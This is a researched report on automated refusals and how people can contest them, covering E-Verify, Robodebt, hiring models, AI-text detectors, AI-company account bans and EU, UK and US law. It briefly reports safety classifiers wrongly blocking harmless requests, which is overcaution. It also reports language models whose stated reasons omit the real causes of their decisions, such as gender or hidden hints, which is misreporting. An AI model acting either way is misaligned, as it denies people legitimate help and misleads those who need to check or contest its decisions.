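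Some of the harm isn't financial. Of the 181 workers who described their reaction to a mismatch, 54 felt scared, nervous or tense, 29 felt angry or annoyed, and 11 felt embarrassed. Another 17 were hesitant to contact the agencies. Hesitation affects the formula in two ways, because it is a harm in itself and it lowers the chance of correction.

The cost of a false acceptance is even more disputed, partly because people disagree about what the harm is. Announcing the notices to contractors, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that "American taxpayer dollars should never be used to employ illegal aliens." Someone who holds this as a principle will set A very high. Others count lower wages for competing workers, or the unfair advantage of firms that hire illegally, which a staffing agency described to Westat. An economist might subtract the value of what the unauthorized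 worker produces, which could make A small or negative in purely economic terms.

These disagreements change the answer a lot. With a 50 percent chance of correction, setting A at $50,000 lowers the threshold from 50 percent to 9 percent, and setting it at $500 raises it to 91 percent. The formula can't resolve the disagreements, but to use it, an official who wants to refuse people on weak evidence has to say how bad a false acceptance is.

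Neither kind of voting error has a market price. If losing one lawful vote is as bad as counting one unlawful vote, then L equals A and, without any corrections, the threshold is 50 percent. But many noncitizens on the rolls never vote, as the Georgia figures showed. Leaving such a person on the roll for another month while someone checks the files therefore does very little harm, whereas removing a citizen just before an election can't be undone afterward.

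### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, took years to correct its errors in the scheme widely known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, Centrelink used the scheme to demand that people repay benefits they had supposedly received by understating their income. These demands had the effect of refusing people benefits they had already received.

Centrelink had the annual income figures that employers reported to the tax office, but entitlement to benefits depended on income in each two-week period. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year. Like Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages, this made people with uneven earnings look as if they had been hiding income while claiming benefits.

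Under the older process, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, Centrelink instead wrote to recipients and asked them to explain the difference, often for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, Centrelink could raise a debt based on the average. It also charged many people a 10 percent penalty. This put the burden of proof on the recipients, who had the fewest records.

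Lawyers in the responsible department advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so no court considered the question, and the rulings helped only the people who brought those cases. Centrelink kept issuing debts calculated in the same way for more than two years.

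The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in a test case brought by Deanna Amato that her debt wasn't valid. It promised refunds the following May. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, or less than A$300 per person. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

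A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that the government had expected to save about A$4.7 billion, but that the scheme had cost the public about A$565 million more than it saved, even before the second settlement. No value of L can represent the loss described by two mothers, who told the commission that their sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

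For years, recipients paid the financial cost, and some borrowed money or used tax refunds to pay debts they didn't owe. Taxpayers eventually took on much of that cost. If Centrelink had first asked employers for fortnightly pay records, each case would have cost more to process, but many of the debts would never have existed. The cost of checking would have appeared in the agency's budget immediately, while the cost of skipping the check didn't appear there until the courts became involved.

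## What changes when the gatekeeper is a learned model?

People could disprove Robodebt demands with old payslips, if they still had any, and a naturalized citizen can answer an E-Verify mismatch with a certificate. A refusal by a learned model, which derives its rules from examples, is harder to contest. If a hiring model scores an applicant 0.43 and the cutoff is 0.5, no document can show that the score should have been 0.6.

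The refusal may still be wrong. To show that, the applicant would need to know what information the model used and why it led to a refusal. They would also need to know how the model treats similar people, and to have a reviewer who can judge the case afresh.

| What the person needs | E-Verify name mismatch | Low score from a hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The names on Form I-9 and in the file | Everything the model read or measured |
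| The reason | The names differ | Many small effects added together |
| A comparison | Not needed | The same application with one detail changed, or the scores of similar applicants |
| A reviewer | A clerk who can read a marriage certificate | Someone who can judge the applicant's fitness for the job without the score |

Learned models make record errors too. A language model might misread a five-year job on a résumé as a five-month one. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed protocol for verifying claims made by AI agents, would have hiring systems keep evidence of what they claimed about each candidate and the source of each claim. An applicant with that evidence could quickly find the misread job. The evidence would help much less if the system read the résumé correctly but rated it badly.

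Documents can correct some inference errors. If a model wrongly guesses that a 30-year-old woman is a teenager, her passport proves her age, even though it can't show why the model was wrong. But no such document exists for how well she would do a job.

### Guesses about identity and age

Remote identity checks ask people to photograph an ID card and take a selfie. Software then decides whether the card is genuine and whether the faces match. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people recruited by the US General Services Administration. All the participants were who they claimed to be, so every rejection was false.

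The best product rejected 10.5 percent of them, three others rejected between 14.3 and 15.8 percent, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. One of the middle three rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. The best product showed no significant difference between groups, but the margin of error was 4.5 percentage points either way, so groups with rejection rates of 7 and 14 percent would both have counted as treated equitably.

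Participants didn't learn whether a check had failed, so they couldn't take a sharper photo and try again, as a real applicant often could. On the other hand, the results exclude people who abandoned the test, some for technical reasons.

These rates are far above E-Verify's 0.3 percent. If 2 percent of the people an agency checks are impostors and the best product catches all of them, about 84 percent of its rejections would still be wrong. That might be tolerable if a rejected person can show the same ID card at a counter the next day, but much less so if the selfie is the only way to prove their identity.

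OpenAI's age checks for ChatGPT are a milder case. In January 2026 the company began predicting which users are under 18 from signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day its owner is active (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teen version, which restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. This is a sensible default if a false rejection does little harm, and here the user keeps the account. An adult can correct the mistake by submitting a selfie or an ID through a company called Persona, and OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. This is better than the DHS system Westat studied, where a worker could clear a mismatch and get the same one at the next job.

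Correcting the error also burdens users, who must show their face or an ID to a third party, Persona, to regain the access they had before. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI doesn't receive them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in the teen version and saw the check as an invasion of privacy.

OpenAI promised at launch that wrongly classified users would "always" have a fast way to confirm their age. According to its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, adults moved into the teen version by a new prediction can verify their age at any time, but in other situations the option depends on the account. OpenAI acknowledges there that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate.

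### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration, which paid childcare benefits, used a learned model to score applications by how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that the system gave them no reason for the scores.

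The authorities stopped many parents' payments and demanded large sums back, often over minor mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory handling of nationality data, including in the risk model. Harsh repayment rules and investigations that staff had begun without the model also caused much of the harm.

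The tax administration could have recorded a parent's nationality correctly and still treated her unfairly, because the error was in using nationality as a sign of fraud. Proving her nationality would have changed nothing. She could discover the error only by knowing which factors the model used, and the officials reviewing her file didn't know them either.

Deleting the nationality field, an obvious first step, may not have been enough. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that hiring software can disadvantage a group even without race or sex as an input.

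### A hiring screen based on games

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a deployed hiring system, found this pattern in about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, which the software company pymetrics had scored from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The models didn't recommend about 42 percent of applications, and hiring managers were unlikely to consider those further.

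Under the "four-fifths rule" used by US regulators, a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of the highest group's rate is a warning sign if the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics passed, recommending 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent of those from white applicants, a ratio of 90 percent. But 10.6 percent of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. These failures occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model and the games didn't ask about race.

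Bommasani and colleagues calculated that 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have succeeded if the failing positions had recommended them at the same rate as the most favored group. This figure is not a count of false rejections, because nobody knows which of the rejected people would have done the job well if they had been hired. By contrast, whether an E-Verify refusal is correct depends on whether the worker is authorized to work.

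Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against that person at several employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, more than chance would predict. By contrast, in a large experiment that sent fictional applications to 108 US companies, rejections followed the pattern expected if each company decided independently.

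The researchers then had 495 different pymetrics models score the same 939 randomly chosen applicants, which would be impossible with human recruiters. At least 52 of the models would have recommended each applicant. Some of the people rejected everywhere they applied had therefore applied to the wrong few jobs, but they could not have known that from a rejection letter.

### Language models that read résumés

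An auditor can test a language model by changing only the name on a résumé. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 14 models and about 6,000 real job postings. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates, identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and had it output "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They ran a similar test comparing men and women.

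These are the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favored white and male names. No later model significantly favored white or male names, and many favored Black or female names. The smallest gaps, such as GPT-5.4-mini's, are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues based their design on a field experiment that found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of white names at large US companies, so the newest models may be fairer on this measure than the recruiters they replace.

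An average can hide how often the name changed the answer, though. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by only 3 points overall, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. These figures imply that it favored the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white name in about 1,460. Among the newer models, Gemma-4-31B changed its answer least often, in 2.3 percent of pairs. The models ran on settings meant to remove randomness, so most of these differences shouldn't be due to chance.

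An applicant who could show that the same résumé passes under another name would have an excellent case, but applicants can't run that test themselves, though an employer can. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a tool that would run alongside an employer's recruitment software and audit individual decisions, because existing fairness tools mostly compare groups.

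A model that is fair on one question can be unfair on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying gender and ethnic background while keeping the work history, education and skills identical. Five models, most of them older than the newest in Gao's test, estimated salaries for these versions in two roles, regular recruiter and senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions. With GPT-4o-mini as a regular recruiter, the difference was $899.

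Part of that gap came from wording. The male versions described the candidate with words like "technical" and the female versions with words like "understanding," as human references often do. In a smaller test that kept the wording the same, names, titles and pronouns still made a difference in three of four models for the regular recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. A human reader could also respond to those adjectives, so not all of the gap is a response to gender itself.

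The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarizes many studies in which models scored women slightly higher, and one in which ChatGPT reproduced the male-oriented language of job advertisements. Telling a model not to discriminate isn't a reliable fix. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that such instructions stopped working once the test included realistic details. Models could infer race or gender from hints such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning didn't reveal it.

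### Software that detects AI-written text

Universities and publishers use detectors to judge whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. A 2023 study by Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors on average wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth graders. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged almost 98 percent of the TOEFL essays.

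The likely reason is that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. Liang's team tested this by having ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, which made the detectors much less likely to flag them. A student wrongly accused of using ChatGPT could therefore pass the check by using it. When the team simplified the American essays, the detectors became more likely to flag them.

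Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its own product showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, which is shorter than it recommends. That is a fair point about one product, but teachers do set short assignments. *Style as a Confound* (2026) raises a different objection, that non-native writers may also differ in their subjects or writing habits, so it compares original and edited versions of the same academic text to keep the author and content constant.

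Native speakers' formal writing can also be falsely flagged as AI-generated. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes research in which literature reviews were especially prone to false flags, and another study in which the false-flag rate exceeded 8 percent for some types of medical informatics journal. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the evidence that autistic writers are falsely flagged is only anecdotal so far.

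That paper also explains why these accusations are hard to answer. A plagiarism checker shows the passage a student supposedly copied, and the student can point out that it is a quotation. A detector returns a label and a probability, with nothing to check them against. The student can produce drafts or notes to show how they wrote the essay, but has to hope the teacher will weigh them against a number that looks scientific.

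### Banned accounts at AI companies

AI companies run gatekeepers of their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detects violations of its rules in real time with classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes. It also publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The latest figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026):

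| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals about 25-fold. The classifiers may have made more mistakes, reviewers may have become more generous, or a single fault may have led to thousands of bans that staff later reversed together. Anthropic's totals don't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the reasons for bans and reversals or show which bans were automatic. They also omit how long appeals took and how many were still waiting, which matters because Anthropic's *Safeguards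 warnings and appeals* warns users of slower replies than normal.

The method used earlier for insurers and Facebook gives a range of 0.4 to 97 percent for the share of bans that were wrong in the first half of 2026. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. They probably weren't, since many banned accounts presumably belonged to spammers or people opening accounts in bulk, who just open another one rather than appeal.

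Some Anthropic account bans would be easier to contest than others, depending on the reason. Someone banned for signing up from an unsupported country might be able to prove where they live. Someone banned for repeatedly breaking the usage policy would need to see the messages in question and the rule they supposedly broke. Anthropic's help page doesn't describe a way to get either. Banned users can usually still export their data, which limits the damage.

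OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but no worldwide count of bans, appeals or reversals. Its EU filings do cover complaints, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company recorded warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access.

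OpenAI wrote in its earlier *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 that human reviewers typically confirm the individual violations that can lead to termination, and that a person reviews appeals. In the section on accuracy, it reported that a new moderation model had scored 42 percent better on an internal test. Users can't tell how often bans are wrong from a relative improvement in a different system.

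Things can go wrong even with human review. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug. OpenAI's support account confirmed that a "known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked those affected to open a support ticket. The user had already done so and received a standard reply. One thread doesn't show how common this was, but the case resembles E-Verify's April 2025 fault, when people who had followed the procedure still got the wrong result.

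### Blocked requests that never become bans

Most mistakes by safety classifiers probably never appear in appeal statistics. If a classifier blocks a nurse's question about overdoses or a programmer's question about a security flaw, the user sees a refusal and either rephrases the question or gives up. The user has no ban to appeal, so no reversal is recorded.

Repeated false flags can put an account at risk of termination. OpenAI's automated system tracks each account's violations and warns the user that termination may follow, and Anthropic bases warnings to business customers on thresholds applied across their whole account. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. Someone who sends 50 messages a week would get two or three false flags a year, while a company that passes on 100,000 messages a week from its own customers would get about 100 every week. A threshold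 based on the number of flags would penalize the company for its size, but one based on the share of messages flagged would not. Neither company specifies which it uses in the public description of its system.

### Are a model's stated reasons good enough to contest?

A language model can easily give a reason for its decision, but the reason may not be what caused the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. One was 54, intelligent and compassionate. The other was 26, enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. When the younger person was a woman, the model favored her 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders, it favored the older woman 70 percent of the time. Across 100 trials of each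 version, its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

The rejected man in that experiment could have argued about his problem-solving skills forever without getting near the real reason.

Luo and colleagues found the same thing in two newer but fairly small models. They added a hint to factual questions, such as a remark that the user liked one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, the explanation rarely mentioned it. The two models scored 0.23 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the explanation always did. Their remedy is to change the decision to fit the explanation. A second model deletes every fact the explanation didn't mention, and the first model answers again from what is left. In the nurse example, the second model would delete gender from the file.

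This raised the correlation between the facts that influenced the answer and the facts the explanation cited from about 0.3 to about 0.9. The method depends on the second model identifying everything relevant, and it could remove a fact that should have counted. But it would help people who appeal, because the decision would depend much more closely on the reasons they can see.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues are more optimistic (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026). They reasoned that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with questions such as whether an employee would quit or whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then tried to predict the answers, with and without the explanations. The explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them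 and a perfect score. A model's explanation of itself also helped more than one written by a different, stronger model that had given the same answer.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the genders were reversed, it swerved. In an income-prediction task, explanations were more often misleading about education and occupation than about race or sex, so the problem was not mainly hidden prejudice.

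*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about any explanation a model gives for its own answer. The model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to how it reached that answer.

These results suggest that a person refused by a language model should treat its reason as a lead, which often helps but is sometimes badly wrong. The person can test the reason by fixing the stated problem and asking again. If a benefits system gives a missing rent receipt as the reason, and still refuses after the applicant sends the receipt, the missing receipt wasn't the whole reason. An applicant with only one appeal can't safely test the reason this way.

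### What learned models could do better

Learned models could also prevent some of the errors described in this report. A language model could weigh a changed or missing surname against the date of birth, the address history and a scanned marriage certificate. It could also explain a mismatch notice in Vietnamese at any hour and answer the worker's questions, which E-Verify's translated letters can't do.

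There appears to be no published test of a language model on E-Verify or SAVE cases, so we can only guess how many false rejections it would prevent and how many ineligible people it would let in. The nearest evidence comes from hiring. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several general language models with a model built for hiring and found that the general models sorted résumés reasonably well. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness* presents a method that finds and neutralizes the patterns inside a model that correspond to race and gender. In its hiring tests, this usually cut bias to under 1 percent, and always to below 2.5 percent, with little loss of performance.

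A model is also easier to examine than a person, because a recruiter can't forget a candidate's name and decide again. Software can process the same file a second time with the name changed, and Gao and colleagues did this more than 24,000 times for each model.

If a learned model replaced the matching rules in an eligibility check, the refusals that remained would be harder to contest. A worker can now learn that the surname on file is out of date, but with a model might learn only that the records seemed too different overall. An agency could avoid much of this problem by using the model only to clear people whom the strict rules had stopped. Anyone still refused would have a specific mismatch to dispute, though the agency would have to accept that some of the people the model cleared were ineligible.

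## What rights do people have to contest an automated refusal?

To contest a refusal, a person has to know about it, learn the reason, reach a human who can change it and get an answer in time. It also matters which side has to prove its case. No law described here guarantees all five. EU law gives the strongest rights to a reason and human review, while the US rules on credit reports are stronger on deadlines and the burden of proof.

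### Credit scores and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 forbids companies and agencies to make a decision by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result. The company or agency normally has a month to answer.

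The GDPR's rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that the rule didn't apply to it after a lender turned down a loan applicant who had received a poor SCHUFA score. It said that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A lender that treats the score as one factor among many may still fall outside the rule.

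The EU's top court ruled on the right to an explanation in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak, and the credit agency wouldn't explain the rating, citing trade secrets. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the agency must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, and that if it claims a trade secret, it must take the claim to an authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

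Giving someone the formula isn't enough, but the court suggested that an agency could instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the comparison that a person refused by a learned model needs. A customer who learns that earning €200 more a month would have got her the phone can check whether the agency has her income right, though she can't show that the €200 shouldn't matter.

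Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped that change, and EDRi welcomed this in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that negotiations were still going on in late May.

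### Did the AI Act's right to explanation move too?

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits and credit scoring. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Operators must assign overseers with the necessary training and authority, and tell people that such a system is involved in a decision about them. The evidence on overseers suggests that human oversight will help most where they have information the software lacked. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so these duties may not cover a frozen bank account.

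These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The amendments to the EU AI Act did not postpone Article 86, the right to explanation. They postpone three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date stayed the same. Going by the text, people have therefore been able since August to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision, in the words of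 the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

The right probably does very little in practice yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those that Parliament and the Council postponed. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. But under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterward. Read literally, that exempts every hiring model now in use from both Article 86 and the postponed duties. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. No court seems to have ruled on any of this.

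Once it takes effect, Article 86 will fill a gap by covering decisions that a human makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It gives no right to a new decision, but if the explanation reveals a breach of the Act, the person can complain to a regulator. It also doesn't apply where the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation, as the consumer group BEUC points out in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). And it probably wouldn't cover a plain record check like E-Verify's, since the Act doesn't treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI. For record errors, the GDPR's right to have wrong data corrected is more useful.

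### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten Article 22. Since February 5, 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can generally make significant decisions by software alone. The restriction now applies only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity (Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*). In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards."

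The safeguards are substantial. The organization must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to reach a human and contest the result. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, from June 19, 2026 it must also have a process for data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days. A refused person can no longer argue that the organization shouldn't have automated the decision. This loss is smaller than it sounds for any one person, since EU companies can often rely on a contract or consent, but it makes the UK more dependent on people challenging decisions after they are made.

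The safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. Ministers can define "meaningful" in regulations, as Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes. If their definition included sign-offs as quick as the 1.2-second ones by Cigna's doctors, the safeguards would offer almost no protection.

### Due process, applied to E-Verify

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The Constitution does require due process when a public body takes away someone's liberty or property, and the usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case from 1976. George Eldridge objected that the government had stopped his disability benefits without a hearing. The Court weighed three things:

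- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that written medical reports were fairly reliable and that a later hearing with back pay was enough. The two sides' estimates of the reversal rate ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions they counted, and the Court gave neither figure much weight.

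Suppose E-Verify issues a mismatch for a naturalized hotel cleaner, her manager never passes on the notice, and she is dismissed after a final nonconfirmation. She stands to lose her wages immediately and get no back pay. The error rate again depends on which group is counted. Westat estimated that in fiscal year 2009 only 6 percent of final nonconfirmations were wrong, but 35 percent of authorized workers with a mismatch received a final nonconfirmation. The second figure seems more relevant to her because she is an authorized worker with a mismatch.

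If USCIS had reviewed all 190,165 final nonconfirmations that year a second time, at the $34 it then spent on each contested mismatch, the reviews would have cost about $6.5 million. If wrongly losing a job costs a worker $10,000, the reviews would have covered their cost by saving the jobs of about 650 of the 11,948 authorized workers, or one in 18. The cleaner therefore has a good case on the balancing test.

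She may never get that far. Her employer dismissed her, so the government could argue that it took nothing from her. She would reply that its wrong answer caused the dismissal, and no court seems to have settled the point. As described earlier, the E-Verify law also shields her employer and offers her no compensation. The Privacy Act lets people sue an agency that won't correct its records, but with narrow exceptions it excludes noncitizens who aren't permanent residents, the group that gets wrong mismatches most often.

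Since 1988, the US Privacy Act has generally barred federal agencies from cutting off a benefit because of a computer match until they have independently verified the information and given the person notice and time to contest it, normally 30 days. A similar rule in Australia would have required Centrelink to check people's wages before sending Robodebt demands.

Due process claims have helped some people challenge automated decisions. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers go to trial over a secret formula that rated their performance, because they had no way to check their scores, and the school district settled. In 2022, seven years after Michigan's MiDAS software stopped deciding unemployment fraud cases alone, the state's highest court ruled that people wrongly accused could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

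### Disputing a credit report or background check

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers the reports that private companies compile on people, including background checks for employers. A lender or employer that refuses someone because of such a report must tell them and name the company that supplied it. An employer must also give the person a copy before turning them down. The person can then dispute an entry free of charge, and the reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete any entry it finds wrong or cannot verify.

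The rule that a company must delete entries it can't verify puts the burden of proof on the company. If a background check lists a conviction that belongs to another man of the same name, and the company can't confirm whose it is, it must delete the entry. In E-Verify, the same uncertainty leads to a final nonconfirmation.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people correct errors in their files, but an employer doesn't have to reconsider an applicant whose file has been corrected, and may have already hired somebody else. A person whose file is accurate can't use the dispute procedure to argue that the score weighs it badly, though a separate law requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit. People can sue under the Act, and a willful violation entitles them to between $100 and $1,000 even if they can't prove a loss.

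### Colorado's law and the Workday case

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one on May 14, 2026, before the original took effect. The new law covers software that "materially influences" an important decision, and requires notice, documentation and rights for the person affected, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports that a refused person must get a plain-language explanation within 30 days and can ask for human review, and for corrections "where commercially reasonable."

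Colorado's replacement AI law is due to apply from January 1, 2027, but the date isn't certain because the attorney general has to finish writing the rules first (Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026)), and a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains in *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Someone who never gets an explanation can therefore report the violation but can't sue over it.

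People who suspect discrimination can sue under older laws. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through recruiting software made by Workday and was rejected every time. In a 2023 lawsuit, he argues that the software has a "disparate impact," meaning it rejects some groups disproportionately, even if nobody intended it to. Workday's defense, like SCHUFA's, was that its customers make the decisions. The judge ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency but could be its customers' "agent" if they had handed it the job of rejecting candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

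In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, a step that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described as a low bar. The group may include millions (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)), but applicants had to opt in by March 7, 2026. Workday argues that federal age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed. The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

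This route suits inference errors because Mobley doesn't have to prove that any particular employer should have hired him. He needs statistics on how the software treats older applicants. Workday and its customers hold those statistics, and a court can order them to produce them. But after more than three years, the case hasn't got anyone a job interview.

### The routes compared

| Route | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Deadline | Who must prove what |
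|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | On request | On request | One month to answer | Operator must justify automating the decision, but not the score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Separate duty, from December 2027 | On request | No | None stated | Person need only consider the effect harmful |
| UK since February 2026 | Yes | Yes | On request | One month to answer | Operator must show that it has safeguards |
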